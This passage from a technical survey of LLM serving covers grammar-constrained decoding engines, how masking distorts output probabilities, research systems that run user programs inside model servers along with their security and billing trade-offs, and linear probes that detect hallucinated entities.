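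*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer engine that computes most masks only when generation first needs them and reuses the parts that different grammars share. This suits AI agents, because their available tools, and therefore their grammars, change from request to request. When the researchers drew 500 tools at random for each request, no complete grammar recurred, but the engine could reuse 95.6% of the parts.

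*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026, a different group with the same leading surnames) describes the opposite approach, PSC, which works out in advance which stacks permit which tokens. The engine then reads the stack once per step and looks up a complete mask.

The table combines their measurements with results from two other papers. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested engines on about 10,000 real schemas. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) tested lists of 10 to 10,000 allowed names. A microsecond (μs) is a millionth of a second.

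| Engine | Preparation time | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 3.5–8 s for typical JSON schemas | — |
| XGrammar | 3–239 ms for name lists; over 1 s for tool calls | 5–10 μs for name lists; 26,000 μs for JSON schemas; 310,000 μs for Java |
| llguidance | 1–24 ms for name lists | 73–141 μs for name lists; 73 μs for JSON schemas; 1,350 μs for Java |
| XGrammar-2 | About 10 ms for tool calls | 126 μs for JSON schemas |
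| PSC | 28–53 s for a JSON schema; 8 minutes for Java; up to 80 minutes for SQL | 2–3 μs for all of these |

XGrammar's times vary so much because its method works well only when few tokens depend on the stack. Moskal and colleagues saw similar variation in their tests, where half of XGrammar's masks took under 8 μs but others took tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Developers of competing engines made all of these comparisons, so anyone choosing an engine should test it on their own schemas.

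Small differences in mask time often don't matter, because the CPU can compute the mask while the GPU runs the model. The mask causes no delay if it is ready before the model finishes. Geng and colleagues measured about 16 milliseconds per token for an unconstrained 8-billion-parameter model. A 73 μs mask fits easily into that time, but a 310,000 μs mask would make generation about 20 times slower. Masks are more likely to cause a delay in large batches. If one CPU thread serves 256 requests at 73 μs each, the masks take 19 milliseconds per step.

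XGrammar-2 added at most 6% to total response time in its developers' tests. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) likewise describes the engine's overhead as negligible for simple grammars. It also reports finding no other engine that could process its more complex grammars.

Constrained decoding can be faster than ordinary generation. When a schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of a required field, the server can insert that text without having the model generate each token. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the Guidance library, which now uses llguidance, took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, roughly half the usual time.

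A fast engine is no help if it ignores part of the schema. Geng and colleagues ran the official JSON Schema tests, which cover 45 groups of features. XGrammar allowed invalid output in 38 groups and Guidance in one, although Guidance rejected at least one schema in 25 groups. Rejecting a schema is safer, because the developer learns of the problem immediately. Several of the researchers also developed Guidance, and the engines have changed since early 2025. Programs should still check each finished reply with an ordinary JSON validator.

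### How masking distorts the model's preferences

A mask blocks tokens that cannot lead to a valid answer, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach one. Suppose a developer asks for the capital of Australia and allows only names from a list of world cities. The model starts with "The" with probability 0.9, because its most likely answer is "The capital is Canberra", and with "Canberra" with probability 0.1. The mask has to allow "The" because the list includes The Hague.

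| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share with masking | Share of the model's own valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "The" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B, "Canberra" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 10% | 91% |

With the mask applied at each step, the server picks "The" 90% of the time and must then continue with "Hague", however low its probability, so 90% of the answers are "The Hague". If the model wrote freely and the developer kept only the valid answers, 0.090 ÷ 0.099 = 91% of them would be "Canberra", and "The Hague" would be the least common.

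*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows that masking invalid tokens can distort the probabilities of valid strings even when the model assigns every string the same probability. Its example grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. This leaves 17 valid strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. The model should produce each of them 1/17 of the time. With the mask, it starts with 0 half the time, so half of its outputs are 00000.

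### Repairs and their costs

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance of a valid ending. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes this chance as h and derives the rule:

corrected probability = model's probability × h(text with the token) ÷ h(text so far)

For Canberra this gives 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.099 = 0.91. In practice h is unknown, because computing it would mean adding up the probabilities of every valid ending. The repairs either estimate h or avoid needing it.

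**Changing the prompt** is the easiest way to reduce the distortion, because the mask then has less probability to block. If the developer asks for "the city name only" and the model then starts with "Canberra" 95% of the time, the masked answer is The Hague only 5% of the time.

**Rejection sampling** lets the model write without a mask and discards invalid answers. The remaining answers exactly follow the model's own distribution among valid answers. In this example, the method needs about ten attempts per valid answer (1 ÷ 0.099), but it would need about a million if only one answer in a million were valid.

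**Grammar-aligned decoding**, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates h from earlier samples. It first assumes that every allowed token will lead to a valid ending (h = 1), so the first sample is drawn as in ordinary masking. If that sample is The Hague, the server records that the mask blocked 99% of the probability after "The" and lowers its estimate of h there to 0.01. The weights become 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "The" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "Canberra", so the next sample is Canberra 92% of the time. Once the server has also sampled Canberra, this probability becomes the exact 91%.

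Real answers have many more branches, and the server gets information about a branch only by sampling it. The estimates also depend on the prompt, so the server has to start again from ordinary masking for each new one. The method therefore helps a developer who wants hundreds of samples for one prompt, such as alternative versions of a program, but not a chatbot that answers each question once.

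**Sequential Monte Carlo steering** generates many partial answers at once. The server weights each one by the total probability of the tokens the mask allowed, then copies answers with high weights and drops those with low ones. Suppose 90 of 100 partial answers start with "The" and have a weight of 0.01 each, while 10 start with "Canberra" and have a weight of 0.9 each. The total weights are 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 for "The" and 10 × 0.9 = 9 for "Canberra", so on average about 91 of the 100 copies will continue from "Canberra".

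The accuracy of steering depends on the number of partial answers. With only ten, there is a 35% chance that none starts with "Canberra", and the method returns Canberra about 61% of the time. Rejection sampling is the better choice here because it is exact, and the ten attempts it needs take roughly as much computation as ten partial answers. Steering is more useful when valid answers are so rare that rejection sampling would almost never find one.

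**Training** can move the extra computation to an earlier stage. *GrammarRL* (2026) has a model generate answers under the mask, rewards it for the quality of each complete answer, and penalises it for moving too far from the original model. The trained model can then use ordinary masking without extra samples. This only works for people who can train the model, and customers of closed providers often can't.

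*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends Park and colleagues' analysis to speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. Developers should not expect speculative decoding to remove the distortion.

### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

Geng and colleagues describe a dispute among researchers over whether format constraints lower the quality of answers. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that restricting the format made models perform worse. In reply, Will Kurt, writing for the company behind Outlines, blamed inadequate prompts, missing information and badly designed schemas.

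Geng and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks from this dispute, using Kurt's prompts. The model replied with a JSON object containing a "reasoning" field followed by an "answer" field.

| Method | Joining last letters of names | Tracking swapped objects | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 50.7% | 52.6% | 80.1% |
| XGrammar | 51.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| llama.cpp | 52.0% | 52.6% | 82.4% |
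| Outlines | 53.3% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Guidance | 54.0% | 55.9% | 83.8% |

No engine made the results worse, but many of the gains are small and the test covers only one model. The test compares JSON output with and without a mask, so it does not measure whether the model would have reasoned better in plain prose.

Small models gain more from output constraints when they often fail to follow the format. In the PSC tests, a schema raised the share of exactly correct JSON replies from 55.6% to 68.7% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 28.3% to 56.6% for Gemma 3 270M. Enforcing the grammar of the programming language Go hardly changed how many programs worked on the first attempt, probably because the models' main difficulty was the program's logic, which a grammar does not correct.

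These results are consistent with each other if masks themselves are mostly harmless and particular designs cause the damage. A schema that puts the answer first makes the model answer before it has reasoned. A pattern can also exclude the model's usual way of writing something. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model would normally write 89,000, but the mask blocks the comma and the model writes 890000 instead.

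Developers can avoid much of this by leaving the reasoning free and constraining only the answer. Moskal and colleagues show a grammar that accepts any text between the markers that open and close the reasoning, followed by either a JSON address or a refusal. The refusal option matters as much as the free reasoning, because without it a model that lacks the address has to make one up. A schema for extracting data should likewise allow null or a similar value when information is missing.

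XGrammar-2 applies the same idea to tools. The model writes freely until it produces a tag that names a tool. The engine then enforces that tool's schema until the call is complete. Ordinary grammars can also describe this, but less efficiently. With 100 tags, an ordinary grammar took 15.5 seconds to prepare, compared with 2 seconds for XGrammar-2's built-in feature.

### What hosted models allow

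Customers of closed models once had no way to use constrained decoding. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that the method needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which OpenAI's API did not return. A list of 20 candidate tokens is not enough, because all 20 may be invalid. The provider has to mask invalid tokens on its own servers, and OpenAI began doing this for JSON schemas in August 2024.

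Early support for schemas was narrow. Geng and colleagues found that OpenAI accepted 89% of simple schemas for function calls but only 9% of a set of large schemas from GitHub, while Google's Gemini accepted 86% and under 1%, respectively. When OpenAI accepted a schema, the output almost always complied with it. By May 2025, according to Moskal and colleagues, OpenAI had switched to llguidance, which let it support more schema features.

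With GPT-5, OpenAI also introduced tools whose input, written by the model, must match a regular expression or a context-free grammar, and its current models still support them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* explains that a developer defines a tool and attaches a grammar written in the syntax of Lark, a parsing library. The grammar does not apply to ordinary replies, so a developer who wants a constrained answer has to have the model give it through a tool call.

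In the guide's main example, GPT-5 has to write a query for the five most recent orders per customer, using one grammar for Microsoft's version of SQL and another for PostgreSQL. Each query uses the correct syntax for its database, but both return the five most recent orders overall, not five for each customer. Neither grammar includes any way to group orders by customer, so the model could not have written a correct query.

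OpenAI warns of several other failures:

- The API rejects grammars that are too complex, and it does not support some features of Lark and of regular expressions.
- The part of the parser that splits text into symbols always takes the longest match. If a grammar divides free text among several symbols, the first may take text meant for the others.
- An unbounded pattern can lead to very long or repetitive output that is valid but meaningless. OpenAI recommends limits on length, examples in the prompt and more reasoning.

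It also advises developers to describe the grammar to the model, which helps for the same reason that the better prompt helped in the Canberra example.

While OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted temperature and top-p, which adjust probabilities, both still offer controls that enforce a format.

### Rules that a grammar cannot express

Some rules depend on more than the form of the text. A program can restrict a model to legal chess moves by listing the available moves before each request and sending the list as a pattern. This does not work for an invoice whose total must equal the sum of its lines, because the model writes the lines and the total in the same reply, so the program cannot know the correct total in advance. A context-free grammar cannot do the addition either.

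Arbitrary selection code receives the full next-token distribution at each step and can choose a token by any method, including one that changes during the reply. Gim and Zhong note that a server's built-in support for JSON, regular expressions and grammars does not cover such methods, which is one reason they want to run users' code inside the server.

This freedom makes it easier to write rules that lead to a dead end. Suppose a schema limits the total to two digits and the model has already written lines that add up to 108. No token can satisfy both the schema and the rule that the total must match the lines, so the mask blocks every token. A correct grammar engine avoids such dead ends by allowing only tokens that can still lead to a valid output. Custom code has to look ahead too, or return to an earlier point and try again.

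## Running users' programs inside the model server

Selection code that looks ahead or goes back must read the model's probabilities and respond at every step. If the code runs on the customer's computer, the server has to send a distribution for each token and wait for a reply. At about 200 kilobytes each, the full distributions for a 1,000-token output come to 200 megabytes. Hidden states are larger still. In a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, they take up 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for the whole output.

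Sending each distribution to the customer also slows the reply. Suppose the model needs 20 milliseconds per token and a message takes 50 milliseconds to reach the customer and return. On a 100-megabit connection, each distribution takes another 16 milliseconds to transfer. A 1,000-token reply then takes 86 seconds instead of 20. The GPU can work for other customers during the waits, but the reply's KV cache still takes up part of its memory.

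Sending only 20 candidates per token would almost eliminate the transfer time, but the network delay would remain and the reply would still take 70 seconds. Gim and Zhong therefore want customers to send their code to the server, where it can act on each distribution without going through the network. Such code can be smaller than one full distribution. In *Pie*, Gim, Ma and colleagues (2025) compiled a basic text-generation program to 129 kilobytes.

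### Microsoft's controllers

Microsoft's *AI Controller Interface* (AICI) describes the most cautious design. The server keeps its ordinary generation loop and calls the user's program, a controller, three times per token:

1. **Before the token**, the controller can stop the reply, pause it or split it into parallel branches.
2. **During the computation**, the controller runs on the CPU while the GPU works out the logits. It prepares a mask, which the server applies when it samples. It can also go back to an earlier point or insert fixed text.
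3. **After the token**, the controller learns which token the server chose and updates its records.

This works for rules about text, such as patterns and grammars, but not for a rule like "go back if the top two candidates are close", because the controller does its main work before the GPU has computed the new probabilities.

In Microsoft's example, a user asks for 122.3 × 140.4 and sends a pattern meant to allow only a number, though it would also accept a lone decimal point.

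According to *Artificial Intelligence Controller Interface (AICI)*, the guide that accompanies Microsoft Research's code, one generation step takes 20 to 50 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a controller needs about 0.3 milliseconds to find the tokens that a regular expression allows, and 2 milliseconds for the grammar of the programming language C. Both finish long before the GPU finishes the step. Sampling takes about 0.3 milliseconds longer per step with 10 replies in parallel and 0.7 milliseconds longer with 40, at most 3.5% of a step.

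### Symphony's single call

Gim and Zhong's design, Symphony, hands the loop itself to the user. The server offers one operation for running the model:

pred(KV cache, tokens and their positions) → one next-token distribution for each token

The user's program calls `pred`, chooses a token by any method, and calls `pred` again with that token. To check several drafted tokens, it passes them all in one call and compares each with the distribution returned for the preceding position.

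Symphony treats the KV cache as a set of files. Suppose a program must answer ten questions about the same manual. It opens the file holding the manual's keys and values, makes ten copies, and starts a thread (a part of the program that runs alongside others) for each question. The copies share the manual's data in memory, so the GPU processes the manual only once. Programs can also extract part of a file, merge files or lock them, and a file can outlast the program that made it. The server checks permissions, so an administrator could let every program read a system prompt but not change it.

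Symphony has two schedulers. One runs the users' threads on the CPU, as an ordinary operating system does. When a thread calls `pred`, Symphony blocks the thread and moves it to a pool. The other scheduler assembles batches for the GPU from this pool, using the rate of recent calls to estimate how long to wait for more. When a thread is waiting for a web service, Symphony moves the thread's cache to CPU memory to free GPU memory.

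Gim and Zhong report up to seven times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source server, in a simulation. An application answered questions about 100 documents of 3,000 tokens each, using a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The user's program kept the caches of the 20 most popular documents. At two bytes per number, one document's cache takes about 2.5 gigabytes in such a model, so 20 take 49 gigabytes and all 100 would take 246, far more than an A100 can hold. Knowing which documents to keep helps only if a few are much more popular than the rest, and the advantage appeared only in that case.

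The simulation also left out the design's main overheads. All the programs were identical and started and finished together, which makes them easy to batch. Gim and Zhong reported more modest results in later slides for a talk. Throughput was 4% to 11% lower than that of existing servers for plain text completion, and 15% to 43% higher for Graph-of-Thought, a method that combines several lines of reasoning.

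### Pie's handlers

Pie, from the same group at Yale University, divides the model's work more finely. It calls the functions that do this work handlers and the users' programs inferlets. It has 42 functions, of which 18 concern the model and its memory. The table lists the main ones.

| Purpose | Functions | What a program can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | `alloc_emb`, `alloc_kvpage`, `copy_kvpage` | Reserve space for vectors and for pages of the KV cache (8 to 32 tokens each), and copy cached tokens |
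| Sharing | `export_kvpage`, `import_kvpage` | Offer cached pages to other programs under a name |
| Input | `tokenize`, `embed_txt`, `embed_img` | Turn text or images into vectors |
| Model | `forward`, `forward_with_adapter`, `mask_kvpage` | Run all the layers, with or without a small fine-tuned addition, and hide chosen tokens from attention |
| Output | `get_next_dist`, `detokenize` | Get the next-token probabilities and turn token numbers into text |
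| Scheduling | `create_queue`, `set_queue_priority` | Show the server which calls depend on each other and which are urgent |
| Communication | `http_get`, `send`, `receive` | Fetch web pages and exchange messages with the client |

To generate an ordinary reply, the program calls these functions in a loop. It embeds the prompt and calls `forward`, which fills the cache and returns an output vector. It then calls `get_next_dist` on that vector, chooses a token, embeds the token and calls `forward` again. Written in full, the loop takes 27 lines of code, but a support library reduces it to three.

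Even inside the server, Pie sends a program only the 256 most probable tokens by default, because full distributions would use too much memory. The program can ask for a different number. At eight bytes per candidate, the default list takes about 2 kilobytes, which an ordinary internet connection could carry easily. For programs that need no more than that, the reasons to run code on the server are shorter delays and control of the cache, not bandwidth.

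| | AICI | Symphony | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the generation loop | The server | The user's program | The user's program |
| What the program receives at each step | The chosen token | The full distribution | The top 256 probabilities by default |
| Control of the KV cache | Going back and branching | Files to copy, merge and delete | Pages to reserve, hide, copy and share |
| Network access | None | Yes | Yes |

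### What Pie gained and lost

Gim and colleagues tested Pie on a rented machine with one L4 GPU, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. They ran Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and compared Pie with vLLM 0.6.0 and SGLang 0.4.4, another open-source server. All three systems used the same library to compute attention on the GPU. With vLLM and SGLang, a Python script on a remote client controlled the work, while Pie ran the equivalent program on the server.

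Pie was slower than vLLM on plain text completion. With the 8-billion-parameter model, each token took 65.59 milliseconds on Pie and 64.06 on vLLM, a difference of 2.4%. The difference was 5.6% with the 3-billion model and 11.4% with the smallest. The paper then breaks down the delay by source for the largest model, with 32 programs running at once.

| Source of the delay | Milliseconds per token |
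|---|---|
| Sampling separately from the model's computation | 1.320 |
| Embedding the input separately | 0.070 |
| Returning the probabilities to the program | 0.070 |
| Forming batches from individual calls | 0.050 |
| Passing messages between Pie's parts | 0.007 |
| Running the program in its sandbox | 0.001 |

Sampling accounts for 86% of the extra time. vLLM overlaps sampling with the model's computation, but Pie has to finish the computation, send the probabilities to the user's program and wait for it to choose a token. A combined function that runs the model and samples in one call would remove most of the extra time for programs that don't need their own sampling method. The sandbox adds almost no time.

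According to the paper's abstract, Pie's latency and throughput on more complex work are 1.3 to 3.4 times better than those of existing systems. The introduction gives that range only for throughput, and gives 1.1 to 2.4 times for latency. The detailed results for agents, programs in which a model repeatedly uses tools, are more modest. The three agents tested, all with the smallest model, were ReACT, which called web services, CodeACT, which ran code, and Swarm, which passed messages between agents. On ReACT, Pie reduced latency by up to 15% and raised throughput by up to 30%.

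A ReACT run took roughly four seconds and made eight external calls, so a 15% saving is about 80 milliseconds per call. That is about as long as a network delay, and the Pie paper also identifies round trips as the main factor for the small models. A developer could probably get much of this gain by running a script in the same data centre as vLLM. Pie had no advantage with fewer than two external calls. For models of 8 billion parameters and above, the paper attributes most of the gain to keeping the KV cache while a tool runs, which a script outside the server cannot guarantee.

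The largest agent gain that the paper explains step by step is 3.5 times vLLM's throughput. The test assumed an agent that used some tools far more than others, rarely needed a tool's result, and called most tools only once. The agent's program kept the cached instructions for the popular tools, started each tool as soon as the model had written the call, and hid a tool's instructions after use. This shows well what a developer who knows a workload exactly can do, but the workload was chosen to fit the three techniques. The paper also measured only speed, although hiding part of the prompt could change the quality of the answers.

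Pie also reproduced features that other servers build in. When a user's program enforced a JSON grammar using the llguidance engine compiled into it, Pie was as fast as SGLang and much faster than vLLM. Four methods that explore several lines of reasoning had up to 28% lower latency and up to 34% higher throughput. Starting a program took 10 to 50 milliseconds if the server had already compiled it and 35 to 81 milliseconds if not, even with up to 896 simultaneous launches.

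These comparisons are already dated, since vLLM had reached version 0.29.0 by September 2026, according to *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026). The results also come from one small GPU, and Pie's scheduler sends work to only one machine. A commercial service would have to distribute programs and their caches across many machines, which the Pie paper leaves to future work.

### Batching programs that differ

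A GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory at every step, whether it is extending one reply or fifty, so servers extend many replies at once. This is simple when every request follows the same loop, but users' programs run different operations at different times.

Pie solves part of the problem by batching calls instead of requests. If three programs call `forward` and two call `embed_txt`, the scheduler can form one batch of each type. It can also combine successive calls from one program if they do not write to the same part of the cache. The scheduler must then decide how long to wait for more calls. With 128 programs running, the authors compared four rules:

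| Rule for starting a batch | Requests per second |
|---|---|
| Run each call as it arrives | 5.61 |
| Wait for a set number of calls | 30.09 |
| Wait for a set time | 78.11 |
| Start whenever the GPU becomes free | 84.85 |

Under the last rule, other programs do not wait for a slow one, but the slow program could be delayed considerably. If its code takes 3 milliseconds longer than the others' to choose a token, it may miss the next batch and wait for a whole step, which would add about 65 milliseconds to that token with the 8-billion-parameter model.

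The server is also less able to plan ahead. A conventional server controls every step, while Symphony or Pie receives each of a program's requests only when the program makes the call. Gim and Zhong acknowledge that this may leave the GPU underused, especially when programs differ widely, but their simulation could not measure how much.

### Memory hogs, hostile code and the bill

A user's program can hold GPU memory without producing any text. In Llama 3 8B, each token's cache takes about 131 kilobytes, so an agent with a 10,000-token history occupies 1.3 gigabytes. The model's parameters fill 16 of the L4's 24 gigabytes, which leaves room for six such agents. If all six are waiting for slow websites, the GPU is idle but has no room for a seventh.

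When Pie runs out of cache pages, it stops the most recently started programs until enough pages are free. A seventh agent would therefore lose its work even if all the others were idle. This also favors customers who start early and never release memory. Gim and colleagues suggest giving each program a quota, setting priorities, and moving idle caches to the CPU's memory, as Symphony's design does.

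The server must isolate users' programs to protect the provider and its other customers. AICI and Pie both use WebAssembly, a code format designed to run untrusted programs inside a closed environment. AICI controllers have no access to files, the network or timers. The ban on timers matters because attacks such as Spectre infer secret data from tiny differences in how long an operation takes. Each controller also runs as a separate process, so the server can limit its CPU use.

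Pie gives up some of this protection by letting programs use the network, which they need to call tools. A malicious program could then attack other websites from the provider's address or send out data it found in a shared cache. Gim and colleagues propose granting network access only for named purposes. They also propose capping the number of probabilities a program can read, which would make it harder to extract the model's parameters. They say that commercial use would need much more security work than their paper contains.

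SGLang's simpler approach led to a serious security flaw. An option lets a request carry its own Python code for changing the logits. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026), a public record of the flaw published that May, explains that SGLang's server for multimodal models unpacked this code without checking it. When the option was on, anyone who could reach the server could run any program on it without logging in. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that servers open to untrusted networks were at the greatest risk. Malicious code could still have run in a sandbox, but the sandbox would have limited what the code could reach.

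Billing is also harder, because the number of tokens in the reply no longer reflects how much work the server does. A program that explores three versions of a 200-token answer returns 200 tokens but makes the model generate 600. An agent that waits 30 seconds for a website generates nothing during that time but occupies memory that another customer could use. A fair charge would have to be based on model computation, memory multiplied by the time it is held, CPU use and network traffic.

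AICI already returns a simple usage record. In one example, a script asks for popular types of vehicle and inserts the numbering of a five-item list itself. The model generates 16 tokens, the script inserts 37 (including the prompt), and the record lists a cost of 69. This fits two units per generated token and one per inserted token, though the guide does not state the formula. Inserted tokens count for less because the server can run them through the model together.

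### A whole pass or single layers

Designers have not agreed on how small the operations that programs call should be. Symphony's `pred` covers a complete pass through the model. Pie separates the input and output stages, but its `forward` function still runs all the layers as one unit. Neither lets a program stop after, say, layer 40, read the hidden state and decide what to do next.

If programs could also access single layers, they could end the computation early on easy tokens or use attention scores to decide which parts of the cache to discard. But they would make many more calls to the GPU side. Each of these calls takes 10 to 300 microseconds in Pie, depending on how many programs are running, so one call per layer in an 80-layer model would add between 0.8 and 24 milliseconds per token. Batching would also become much harder, because programs would stop at different layers.

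Part of that overhead comes from Pie using Python to read incoming calls, and faster code could reduce it. But *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a more basic problem. Servers often compile a model into an optimised sequence of GPU operations. A Python function inserted between layers makes the GPU wait for the CPU and forces the server to fall back to a slower method.

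As a compromise, the provider could add fixed operations inside the forward pass without splitting it up. Gim and colleagues suggest a version of `forward` that also returns attention scores, which a program could use to manage its cache without interrupting the computation. Programs could use only the operations the provider had included, but the server could still compile the whole pass and batch the calls.

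### What servers accept today

vLLM and SGLang have both adopted a much narrower extension point, the logits processor, which is code that changes the logits just before sampling. In vLLM, the operator loads it when the server starts. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, a guide to using such code with NVIDIA's serving software, explains that vLLM cannot accept a new function with a request. A customer can only switch on, and pass settings to, a processor that the operator has already installed.

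vLLM's documentation gives a good reason to keep customers' own code out. A processor receives the logits of the whole batch, and the server reorders the rows at every step. A processor that loses track of the order could apply one customer's rule to another customer's reply. SGLang does accept code with a request, as NVIDIA describes, but only if the operator turns on the option involved in the security flaw.

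Custom code can still disable other optimisations. NVIDIA says that custom processing in its TensorRT-LLM engine requires a batch size of 1, which gives up the main source of a GPU's efficiency. vLLM 0.11.1 did not support combining custom processors with speculative decoding, but its newer documentation explains how a processor should handle drafted tokens, so this restriction appears to be gone.

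The operator of a service can also program it at a higher level. MLC's *Microserving LLM engines* splits each request into three calls. The first reserves cache space on one engine, the second has another engine compute the prompt's cache and transfer it there, and the third starts generation. The router's code, which only the operator can write, can then change how several engines divide the work without a restart. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, separating prompt processing from generation reduced average completion time by up to 16% compared with sending whole requests to each engine in turn.

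AICI remains a prototype, and its vLLM server is out of date. Microsoft Research now recommends llguidance to anyone who only wants constrained decoding. That part of the project has succeeded, as OpenAI's use of llguidance shows. A provider can check and limit a schema or grammar much more easily than a program.

Pie is open source, and its developers released version 0.2.0 in October 2025. As of March 2026, the project still recommended the software only for testing and research. Neither Microsoft's descriptions of AICI nor the Pie paper names a hosted service that accepts customers' programs.

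Other researchers are trying to get the same gains without running users' code in the server. *MORTIS* (Ma, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2026) uses a compiler to predict from an agent's source code which parts of its prompts will recur and for how long. The server uses these predictions to reorder the prompt and decide what to cache. On average, tasks finished 1.45 times as fast as on SGLang, and throughput was 1.49 times as high. The method cannot add new ways to choose tokens, but agent developers who mainly want better caching may not need them. It depends on frameworks that build prompts from typed function calls, because the compiler cannot tell where each part of an ordinary text prompt came from.

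Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe*, go further and have AI agents write a complete server for one model, one type of hardware and one workload. These servers matched the speed of vLLM and SGLang on a common set-up and were 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual ones. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could use this approach without having to isolate customers from each other, but a customer of a closed model cannot replace the provider's server.

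## Reading and steering internal representations

Symphony and Pie run all of a model's layers as one unit, so a customer's program can't access the hidden states between layers. But most uses of hidden states don't require the raw vectors. A server can run a probe on them and return one number per token instead of a megabyte, or add a steering vector that the customer supplies. Both operations are small and fixed, so they suit a busy server much better than arbitrary code between layers.

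### How a linear probe learns

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts it into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, and p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to an error. Training has to find w and b. The developer runs labelled text through the model, records h for each token, and moves w and b slightly so that p comes closer to the label y, which is 1 for an error and 0 for correct text:

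w ← w + η(y − p)h and b ← b + η(y − p)

Suppose w and b start at zero and the step size η is 0.1. The probe then gives every token a 0.5 probability of being wrong. Training on a wrong token with h = (1, 2) changes w to (0.05, 0.10) and b to 0.05, which raises the probability for that token to σ(0.30) = 0.57. Over thousands of examples, w comes to point towards the hidden states typical of errors. Training the probe doesn't change the model's own weights.

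A linear probe on vectors of 8,192 numbers has 8,193 parameters. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that the probe's single calculation takes less than half a millisecond. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can find patterns that a linear probe would miss. *Grounding Probes* argues against this because such a network can work out the answer by itself, so its success is weaker evidence of what the hidden states contain. This drawback, though important to researchers, matters little to developers who only want to catch errors.

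Logprobs describe the next token at one position, whereas a hidden state holds information about the whole text so far. A probe can therefore give an estimate before the model writes an answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes this from detection after the answer is written. In the cascade described earlier, a probe on the prompt would let the router send a hard question to the large model without first having the small model write a full reply.

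The first probes for uncertainty were often trained to predict a substitute for correctness. For their semantic entropy probes, introduced in 2024, Kossen and colleagues computed the semantic entropy of sampled answers to each training question and trained a probe to predict that value from hidden states, so the probe needed no sampling once trained. It classified answers slightly less well than the sampling method it replaced. Like that method, it also misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

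### Finding invented names and dates

Labels that record whether a statement is true avoid this blind spot, but they are expensive. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the labelling. They asked five open-weight models for long answers full of names, dates, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported or not. This produced about 25,000 labelled answers.

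The labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a test on Wikipedia passages where the researchers had planted false details, the labelling system caught 81% of the false details and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Labels can also cover more than the mistake. In "born in 2002", only the last token may be wrong, but all of them are labeled "invented". The researchers therefore gradually shifted the training target from every token to the highest-scoring token in each entity. They placed the probe about 95% of the way through the layers and compared it with measures of uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

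| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, new to the probe) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics, new to the probe) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is clearest on long factual answers, probably because many uncertain tokens in those answers are harmless choices of wording. The advantage can disappear on short answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92, so a trivia application could have used logprobs alone.

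The LoRA (low-rank adaptation) probe adds small trainable matrices to the model, which can change what the model writes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a penalty on such changes kept them very small, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact. A linear probe does not change the replies, so it is easier to offer on a shared server, where one model could have hundreds of probes for different customers.

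Even the methods with better scores in the table raise many false alarms. When its threshold was set to flag 10% of genuine entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented ones in LongFact answers. At those rates, in a reply that names 45 genuine entities and 5 invented ones, the probe would flag an average of 4.5 genuine and 3.6 invented entities, so fewer than half of its warnings would be correct.

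Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping a reply as soon as the probe raised an alarm. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Stopping replies this way raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers do not consider the method reliable enough for production. The probe could still be used to choose which statements to look up, since a false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary search instead of a lost answer.

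### New subjects and other models' text

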